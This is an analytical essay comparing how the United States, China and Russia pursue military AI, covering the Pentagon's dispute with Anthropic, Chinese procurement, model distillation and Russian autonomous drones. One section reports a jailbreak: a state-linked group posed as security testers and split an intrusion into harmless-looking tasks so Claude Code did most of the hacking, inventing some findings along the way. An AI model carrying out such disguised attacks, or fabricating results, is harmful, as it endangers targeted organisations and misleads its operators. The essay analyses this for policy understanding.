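The removal did not go smoothly. In a memo of 9 July obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them all by 1 September. The Air Force sent large contractors a similar warning in mid-July, but within weeks they heard that they could ignore it for now, according to the New York Times report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency, which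 intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model throughout. Its senior officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. Current and former officials also said the government was testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

In August Lin struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon stopped using Claude in October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic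 has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), but the court had not decided by 20 November.

The prohibition on mass surveillance protected Americans from their own government, so only the prohibition on autonomous weapons bears on international peace. Both sides based their arguments about it on reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth argued, and the Washington court agreed, that a model with built-in restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation. Both dangers are real. A shutdown would endanger the soldiers who depend on the model, but an autonomous weapon could start a war by attacking the wrong ship.

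The Pentagon's position is also more defensible than its critics allow. An elected government has a strong claim to decide what its armed forces may lawfully do, stronger than a supplier's. The Pentagon's demand for the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons doesn't prove that anyone planned to do so. The penalty is harder to defend. The Pentagon could have just ended the contract, but it also tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Other AI companies will have noticed that asking for a limit can lead to this kind of penalty.

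### AI in American combat

On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that US forces were using Anthropic's products in wartime operations in Iran while the Pentagon and the company argued about them. Trump had ordered a stop to their use nearly three weeks earlier, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving to other models. Commanders had evidently come to depend on Anthropic's products.

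AI had already helped American forces choose targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine-learning software had helped narrow down targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. That software picked out objects in images. A language model can do much more varied work, such as translating an intercepted message, drafting a plan of attack or suggesting what to bomb.

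It matters a great deal which of these jobs the models did in Iran, because an analyst who doubts a translation can ask a colleague to check it, while a commander with an hour to approve several hundred suggested targets may check only a few. Stanley's remark establishes that American forces fight with frontier AI, but it is not evidence that any model chose targets by itself. Too little is public about the operations of 2025 and 2026 to say much more.

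### The replies

Defenders of American policy can point out that critics know so much about it because the United States publishes so much. Anyone can read Hegseth's memo, and Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in open court. China and Russia disclose far less about their military AI, so comparing published documents will tend to make the most open government look the most alarming. The comparison therefore needs care, but this bias does not make the memo's contents any safer. The American record is also incomplete, because the memo has a classified annex.

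The case against the United States is slightly weaker because its actions lag behind its statements. The Cipher Brief criticises the lack of funding after the January strategy, and says China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces at once, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". The Pentagon has since requested a large sum for drones, but Congress still has to provide it. American commanders may not be moving as fast as Hegseth tells them to.

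The United States also has written rules on autonomous weapons, mainly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

Those rules are weaker than they may sound. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so the "any lawful use" clause can cover the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. Hegseth's memo does not repeal or mention the directive. But the directive is not a statute, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. Under the memo, the Pentagon's AI office must also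 bring existing guidance into line with the new strategy. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, so a quiet repeal would be difficult.

On safety, too, the United States has both loosened and tightened its oversight. Trump rescinded the previous administration's safety-reporting requirements soon after taking office in 2025. In August 2026, however, officials told the leading American developers that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, which is a large gap, but a government indifferent to safety would not review models at all.

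Some defenders accept that the United States wants a lead and argue that the lead keeps the peace. Neither a challenger that expects to lose nor a leader content with the existing order has much reason to start a war. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argued in a 2025 RAND collection that faster AI development could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her view but reach the opposite conclusion about racing.

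This argument holds only if the other side can see the lead, because a lead it does not recognise will not deter it. A lead in AI is hard to see, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments may therefore each believe they would win. The argument also depends on the leader being content with the status quo. That is true of the United States in East Asia, where it wants Taiwan's position to stay as it is. It is less true in the Arctic, where Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, a territory of its ally Denmark.

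Finally, China's military plans are older than the policies that its commentators complain about. Its AI plan of 2017 came eight years before Trump's, and FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) traces the modernisation of the Chinese armed forces back over a decade. The competition therefore didn't begin with the Action Plan or the January memo, but this doesn't show that China began it. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced what became known as the Third Offset, a plan to use robotics and autonomous systems to preserve its advantage over China and Russia. American officials said at the time that they were responding to Chinese and Russian missiles, so each government can point to something the other did earlier.

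### The five tests

The United States gives its rivals some reason to fear a first strike, more because of a weapon it wants to build than because of any AI it has now. That weapon is Golden Dome, Trump's proposed missile shield, which would be partly based in space. The New York Times report describes AI as critical to it and says that many experts think the idea fanciful. China and Russia nevertheless called it deeply destabilising in a joint statement of May 2025. Even an imperfect shield might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The fear that AI alone could disarm China is harder to justify, since, as Arbel and Tokson note, many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, but promises of "unchallenged" dominance encourage that fear.

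The evidence that American policy drives China's AI build-up is weaker. Gao's promise that China will prevent American dominance is the sort of reaction the critics predict, but a commentator's speech does not show that China has procured anything in response. The American lead may also be making China more willing to talk. Evan Medeiros, a former official on the US National Security Council, said that Chinese officials refuse to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but "appear more interested in the case of AI", because they see a gap that may favour the United States. American policy has probably added urgency to a Chinese programme that already existed.

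The charge about accidents is the best supported, because it rests on the Pentagon's own orders. Testing takes time, and the memo rewards officials for saving time. One Pentagon official boasted that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days might be enough if the developer had given the Pentagon early access, but otherwise it is very little time to discover how a new model behaves with military data. The order to hurry may not lead to accidents, and the slow progress of the Replicator drone programme suggests that bureaucracy still slows the Pentagon down. But the V-22 crash in 2000 came after developers under time pressure had skipped tests.

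American votes and signatures on international rules are better evidence of the country's stance on shared limits than the Anthropic dispute is. The company's prohibitions bound only one supplier and its customer, and no agreement between states was at stake. The dispute does make it awkward for American diplomats to ask China to keep people in control of weapons, because the Pentagon has just blacklisted a company that asked for something similar.

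The United States uses AI in military operations. It bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was using language models in operations in Iran in March 2026. Whether those operations were justified is mostly a question about Iran, and there is no evidence that AI was the reason for them. A government that decided to fight using Claude would probably have fought without it, though perhaps more slowly.

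If Washington alone changed course, China would still have the ambitions it announced in 2017, and Russia would still be fighting in Ukraine. But the Pentagon could reduce the risk of accidents with American systems without anyone else's agreement. It could restore full testing for any model that helps to choose targets, while keeping Hegseth's deadlines for office software. The United States has enough of a lead over China in computing power to accept a few months' delay for testing, though Hegseth would object that the delay might put that lead at risk.

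## The case that China is the destabilising force

American officials fear losing their lead in AI because of how they expect China to use it. They regard China as a revisionist state that wanted Taiwan and a larger share of world power long before language models existed. They argue that AI will make those ambitions easier to achieve. On this view, American restraint would not reassure Chinese leaders and would only make them think sooner that they could win a war.

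Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI gives each more power to impose its own. They think no technology treaty will settle the conflict because it is political, and they want the United States to keep chips, software and expertise from China and its partners. They consider even the Trump administration too trusting, and complain that its AI Action Plan mentions China only twice.

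The US administration sends mixed messages about China. The Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), says in its preface that the United States does not wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China and that relations are the strongest in many years. On the next page, it says China aims to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation.

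### Taiwan and the 2027 goal

The claim that China is revisionist is strongest over Taiwan, a self-governing island that the People's Republic claims but has never ruled. China's leaders have set goals for the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), for 2027 but published few details. The US Department of Defense thinks the goals require the PLA to be able to win a war over Taiwan with acceptable losses, restrain the United States from intervening, and discourage other countries from taking advantage. Erickson (2026) writes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that purges of senior officers have disrupted this work but not stopped it.

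William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. Chinese officials still call peaceful unification their basic policy, although they have left the phrase out of several important statements since 2024. Meanwhile, the PLA continues to put military pressure on Taiwan. Deseret News (2026) reported that it finished two days of exercises off the island on the last day of 2025, shortly after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan.

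On Taiwan, at least, China is the state that wants to change the present arrangement and is prepared to use force to do so. Its rehearsals for a blockade or an attack threaten that arrangement. Weapons that help the island resist a landing preserve it, though Beijing regards their sale as the provocation.

AI matters in a war over Taiwan because much of the fighting would depend on finding targets. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point while Taiwanese and perhaps American forces tried to sink it. To keep American ships away, the PLA would have to spot them in the open ocean, follow them and pass their positions to missile crews within minutes. Software that quickly sorts satellite pictures and radar tracks would help with each of these jobs, and so could make an invasion look more feasible.

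AI could also make an invasion of Taiwan look more feasible than it is. The PLA uses computer simulations to give its plans what it regards as a scientific basis, and the US Department of Defense is almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to its war games. Xi cannot learn from a simulation how a landing force without combat experience would cope with bad weather, jammed radios and heavy losses. If AI gave Chinese leaders a precise but mistaken estimate of their chances, it could make war more likely without making the PLA stronger.

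### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatisation connects them through sensors and data links. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to interpret the data and help commanders make decisions. RAND (2026) describes intelligentisation as one of Xi's top priorities and part of a plan to match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century. The plan does not depend on superintelligence, and Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, doubts that Chinese policymakers are aiming even for AI that matches people in general ability.

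The PLA's "core operational concept" is multi-domain precision warfare. Chinese planners think of modern war as a clash of systems, in which a force that loses its radars and communications may collapse even if most of its ships are still afloat. Under this concept, satellites, aircraft, ships and drones would feed information into one network. AI would sort it and look for weak points in the American system, such as a data link that many units depend on. Commanders would then choose a target, and missile, air, naval and cyber units would strike it together.

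Little of this is unique to China. Hegseth's January memo also orders the use of AI at every stage from planning a campaign to attacking a target. The more worrying Chinese ideas concern escalation. The PLA's strategy of "active defence" permits pre-emptive attacks in a campaign, and PLA writers on "war control" argue that leaders can control a war's pace and scale. The Department of Defense finds growing comfort with escalation in recent texts, even against the United States. Officers who believe they can control a war this way may start one they cannot stop. However, these texts are not orders, and the Pentagon is hardly a neutral reader of them.

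Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of the PLA's published procurement requests. The Decoder reported that these covered drone swarms, uncrewed combat vehicles, deepfake tools, decision-making systems, and software to track ships and identify targets on land, at sea and in space.

The PLA has also sought servers that could run ordinary commercial models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, for a command system, according to a congressional investigation described in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Other records mention "intelligent attack" on cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising break-ins. Some concern benign uses, such as writing medical records.

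### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to help supply the armed forces, whereas in 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy, though his government now uses the name less often in public.

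When a PLA unit publishes a tender, private firms and universities can bid against the state arms makers. The winner may only need to adapt a product it already sells to civilians, such as image-recognition software. If it does the job well, the PLA may invite it to bid for contracts that are never advertised. Military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, tested how far military-civil fusion has gone. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned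 companies or research institutions with defence ties.

The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is a small amount for building an AI-enabled army. Classified contracts would raise the total by an unknown amount. The number of notices grew steadily but not at the pace of a crash programme, rising by a fifth from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

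The United States also depends on private companies for military AI, but its companies have more room to refuse the government's terms. Anthropic rejected a contract clause and sued the government, with mixed results. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI developer suing the PLA. The congressional investigators also found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the developer known abroad as Z.ai, though what they discussed is unknown.

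Some American analysts see a wider effort to put civilian resources at the PLA's disposal. In *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, Ha (2026) writes that China is probably getting better at mobilising these resources for military purposes. Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reports a related argument about data from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission argued in August that Chinese factories and robots produce data nobody can collect from the internet, and that this could help China develop robots for commercial and military use.

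The commission's 2026 annual report has a chapter on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition", and the commission's members have little incentive to play down a threat. The Chinese news site Guancha called the commission hawkish and quoted the analyst Denis Simon, who said that Beijing sees it as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commission may still be right about factory robots, but the military value of the data is much less certain, because training a robot to weld car doors does not teach it to cross a minefield.

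### Plans and capability

These records show what officers wanted in tenders and what suppliers promised in contracts, but not how well any of it works. Armed forces everywhere buy systems that arrive late or fail, as the Pentagon did with its Replicator drones.

Chinese specialists have their own doubts about military AI. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses the PLA's requests to support restrictions on chips, but an earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare is less alarming. It found specialists worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors and networks, weak testing, and AI that commanders could not trust. The review came out in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1, so some of the worries about models may be out of date, though better language models would not fix the problems with sensors. Chinese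 officers may also exaggerate shortcomings to get more money, and American officials may exaggerate Chinese strength for the same reason.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because China publishes so little. It has released no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and the guidelines that set its military strategy are secret. Outsiders have to estimate even its military spending. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, put Chinese spending on military equipment in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That would be about half of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's total military spending.

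Secrecy of this kind can drive a build-up by itself. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles and hid how many it had, and American analysts feared it would soon have hundreds capable of reaching the United States. By 1961 it had only a handful, but the United States was already building a large missile force in response, which left the Soviet Union further behind. American planners who cannot see how the PLA tests its autonomous weapons have a similar reason to assume that the weapons work and that nobody will restrain them.

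A weaker state has some good reasons for secrecy. If China revealed where its mobile missiles were, they would be easier to destroy, and its leaders would have more reason to fire early. But this does not justify keeping its rules for approving autonomous weapons secret, because China could publish them without revealing where the weapons are.

China could also be more willing to talk to the American military. The PLA rejected a meeting with the American defence secretary in November 2024 and soon afterwards ignored a call request from America's most senior military officer. The Department of Defense thinks China uses such contacts to reward or punish the United States. But in 2024 the two armed forces also resumed several sets of talks that had lapsed in 2020 or earlier.

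### Espionage with Claude

The best-known Chinese use of AI against foreign targets became public because the attackers used an American model. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty companies and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was carrying out security tests for a legitimate firm. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people approved the main steps.

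Anthropic's AI model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a hacking campaign that the company attributes to the Chinese state. Only about four of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude invented some of its findings, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not publish enough technical evidence for outsiders to check the attribution. Dodge and Hochberg treat the campaign as proof of bad faith, since China's premier had proposed new international rules for AI a few months earlier. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article that describes the campaign.

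If Anthropic is right, the campaign shows that a state can now spy on many targets with few people, but it does not set China apart from the United States or Russia. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed in 2014 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into Huawei's servers, and the agency has since tested Anthropic's Mythos model against foreign networks. Russian intelligence entered several American government departments in 2020 through software made by SolarWinds. Spying can even reduce tension between rivals when it corrects an exaggerated fear.

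Sabotage is more dangerous than spying, but preparations for it can look exactly the same. The hackers known as Volt Typhoon, whom American agencies link to the Chinese state, got into American critical infrastructure. The Department of Defense thinks they could have used this access to disrupt military operations in a conflict. The controls of a waterworks offer little intelligence, but an attacker could use them to shut off the water during a war over Taiwan. China is not the only country to make such preparations. American officials told the New York Times in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. There is also no good evidence that Volt Typhoon needed AI. However, AI could let such groups enter more networks at once, and a government that found intruders in its power stations during a crisis might conclude that an attack had begun.

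### Copying American models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude by sending it more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the queries to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its queries to that model within a day.

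Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory in September. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker charge than ordering it. The agencies were careless with some details. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by the middle of 2025, but neither came out until later that year. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of data from Fable 5, but Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, so its data would have had time to influence only the last stages of training. The main accusation still seems sound, because Anthropic had already found much the same thing in its own records.

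Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint, and it admits that distillation is a normal technique when developers use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and "industry standard practice begins". American developers are poorly placed to criticise others for copying, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that several witnesses at a congressional hearing on Chinese espionage in June 2026 described decades of technology theft, while others warned against broad measures aimed at China.

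Copying a rival's product breaks its terms of service and may cost the rival a great deal of money, but it threatens security only through what the copier does next. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and many Chinese developers then let anyone download the result. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House Select Committee on China, reported that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That is a much stronger result than Kimi K3's in July. The committees estimated that a user could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

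The committees cite South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Nothing in their account suggests that the Chinese government was involved, but releasing models openly is still risky because Beijing cannot recall a model that criminals have downloaded. This is an argument against releasing dangerous models openly, whoever makes them. The White House also encourages American companies to publish open models, though the strongest open models are now Chinese.

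### Influence operations and exports

China's AI-aided propaganda has had little measurable effect so far. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a group linked to China posted a recording in which Terry Gou, who had left the race, appeared to endorse another candidate. Microsoft judged that the recording was probably AI-generated and called it the first case it had seen of a state using such material to influence a foreign election. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, won. The PLA's requests for deepfake tools suggest that it wants to improve. A fake order to surrender, issued in the voice of Taiwan's president during an invasion, could do much more harm than a fake endorsement.

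China's AI exports have had more effect. A 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Governments can use facial recognition cameras to catch thieves or to find their critics. The cameras make some governments more oppressive, but they rarely give one state a reason to attack another.

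China has sold or given drones to African governments, and Chinese companies have sold Iran parts for its missiles and drones. According to the US Department of Defense, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, have used Chinese parts in attacks on Red Sea shipping since November 2023. Chinese officials deny responsibility. The parts also have civilian uses, and most of the weapons need little or no AI. These sales are evidence that China does not prevent its companies from arming dangerous customers, but much weaker evidence that China's AI is destabilising.

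### The nuclear build-up

The best reply from China's defenders concerns nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a Pentagon estimate that China had a little over 600 warheads, having added about 100 a year for several years and far fewer in another. The United States has about 3,700. The smaller arsenal is more vulnerable to a first strike backed by a missile shield such as Golden Dome, and more missiles would make retaliation more certain. The Department of Defense itself says the PLA sees nuclear modernisation as a way for the weaker side to offset the stronger side's advantages.

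The timing only partly supports this reply. The rapid growth of China's nuclear arsenal began around 2020, five years before Trump announced Golden Dome. But the United States had withdrawn from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and had interceptors in Alaska two years later, so Chinese planners already had reason to worry about US missile defences.

A less innocent explanation may also be true. If China is certain to be able to retaliate, it is safer from attack, but it is also freer to invade Taiwan, because an American president would have to risk nuclear war to intervene. American planners care which of these purposes Chinese leaders intend the warheads to serve, but the Chinese government shows "no appetite" for arms control talks in which it might explain.

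### Weighing China's conduct

China's record on force and coercion is poor, though not as poor as that of a state at war. It threatens Taiwan constantly, and a group linked to the Chinese state has apparently used AI to break into foreign networks. China has not used AI in a war, while the United States has used it in Iran and Russia is using it in Ukraine.

China has also prompted particular rivals to build up their forces. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Taiwan's legislature approved $7.3 billion over six years for uncrewed systems, and China is Taiwan's only enemy. When the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. These two cases are better evidence of a reaction than any that critics of the United States can offer for the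 effect of American policy on Chinese AI. The Chinese authorities may have equally clear evidence that they have not published.

AI could add more to the incentive for a conventional first strike than for a nuclear one. China cannot disarm the United States with a nuclear strike because American nuclear submarines would survive, and no public evidence suggests that Chinese AI can find them. Conventional forces around Taiwan are far more exposed. The PLA can strike targets 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles away, which puts many American bases and ships within reach. The better AI becomes at finding such targets, the more each side could gain by firing first.

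The risk of accidents is harder to judge for China than for the United States, because Hegseth ordered his officials in writing to hurry and no comparable Chinese order is public. Chinese specialists' worries about testing may mean that the PLA is cautious, or that its testing has real problems. China's refusal to take calls makes any accident more dangerous, whoever causes it. Distillation and the evasion of American export controls don't breach shared limits, because neither breaks an international agreement. China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons does count against it, although its officials seem more willing to talk about AI.

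China could remove the most likely cause of a war with the United States on its own by renouncing force against Taiwan, whatever either country did with AI. If it gave up military AI but kept the threat, Taiwan would still need drones to defend itself. Chinese AI may make an attack easier or more tempting, but the reason for attacking would be China's claim to the island.

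## The case that Russia is the destabilising force

Russia is the only one of the three states fighting a large war of conquest, though China threatens to take territory by force. Ukrainian and European officials, and many Western analysts, think the war matters more than Russia's low rank in AI models and chips. Russia's critics argue that it uses the war to test autonomous weapons, backs it with nuclear threats and tolerates accidents in the process.

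Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the world was living through the most destructive arms race in history because this one included AI. Two weeks earlier, around twenty Russian drones had entered Poland, and NATO aircraft had shot some down. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article, describes Russia as behind in frontier models but becoming "a leader in applying machine learning to acts of war".

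Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, so it has an interest in presenting Russia as a danger to everyone. Most of the physical evidence on Russian AI also comes from Ukrainian investigators, because they collect the wreckage.

### What the wreckage shows

Both armies want drones that can finish an attack alone, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Pilots have also become prime targets.

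The simplest solution to jamming is automatic lock-on. Russia's Molniya is a foam and plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages. Its pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software then follows whatever stands out from the background at that spot, even if jamming cuts the link, though it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Because a person still chooses the target, the Molniya is not an autonomous weapon. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI of this kind. The first versions cost about $300, against about $50,000 for the better-known Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

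The V2U, another small attack drone, goes further. Those that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could still have controlled them, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. The V2U carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by Nvidia, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, which seems right.

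Some claims about the V2U go beyond what the recovered wreckage shows. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that they made decisions as a group. But V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is unconfirmed.

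The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gives the investigators' account. Operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to the petrol station, and it navigated by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. It was then supposed to find its own target, probably a propane tank, using software trained to recognise such tanks. Instead it hit a wall, and the explosion killed three people, including a 19-year-old student.

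The investigators found no antennas on the drones, so nobody was steering them by radio, but a drone without an antenna might simply be flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the drone that killed the three people chose its own target comes from its Nvidia computer, which was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials say that the code on it revealed what the drone had learned to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian outlet's summary of the investigation, points out that this drone's wreckage does not appear in the published article. The claim about the code therefore rests on the officials' word, though it fits the wreckage of two other drones. Reporters photographed the computers in those drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

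If their account is right, the drone was a limited autonomous weapon. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. The deaths show that Russia was testing an unreliable weapon in a city, but not that software decided to kill people, since the drone seems to have missed.

The evidence for autonomy in larger weapons is thinner. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that investigators had found an Nvidia computer in a Shahed-type long-range drone, but said only that it was "believed" to help the drone recognise targets. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can search for their own targets. Ukrainian specialists don't always choose the more alarming explanation. When the Lancet's maker credited the weapon itself with hitting a fast-moving sea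 drone, they studied the footage and told Bondar's team that a person had probably steered it all the way to the target.

Russian companies have also promised much that never appeared. The drone maker Kronshtadt announced in 2021 that one of its aircraft would command a swarm of ten smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used such a swarm, and by August 2025 the company was reportedly heading for bankruptcy.

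Analysts have become less sceptical about Russia's use of AI weapons as the evidence has improved. Early in the full-scale war, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, doubted a manufacturer's claims about an earlier drone. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was still sceptical about AI in both the Russian and Ukrainian armies. Ten months later Bondar, also at CSIS, reached the opposite conclusion about Russia.

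### Perimeter and Poseidon

Russia's most alarming automated system is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders.

By most accounts, Perimeter is dormant until someone in authority switches it on during a crisis. It then uses seismic, light and radiation sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. If it detects them and can't reach the military command, it passes the authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Because people make the last decision, Perimeter is semi-automatic. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it.

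Perimeter may even make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar has only minutes to decide whether to fire, but one who trusts Perimeter to retaliate can wait to see whether the warning is false. But the sensors and communications might fail together during a crisis, leaving a few officers in a bunker to judge what had happened. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. No public evidence shows that it uses modern AI. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Trump, who responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

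Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo the size of a small submarine that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It could set off radioactive ocean swells that would make coastal cities uninhabitable, according to Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025), though few details are confirmed. Putin said a submarine launched the torpedo in a test on 28 October 2025 and that its reactor started, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Russia had tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a week earlier. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon as standard, went to sea in August 2026, according to Russian military bloggers quoted in The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026).

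Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo has to be autonomous because radio waves barely penetrate seawater, though its software may be no more advanced than an autopilot. It is far too slow to destroy American missiles before launch, so it makes sense only as a weapon of retaliation, and Putin presented it in 2018 as a way round American missile defences. That is fairly reassuring for crisis stability. The greater worry is that its operators may be unable to recall it after launch, or to find it if it breaks down.

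Russia's record with such machines is poor. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials concluded that a crew had been recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed. The Russian authorities first described the explosion as an accident with a liquid-fuel engine. They later resumed testing the missile.

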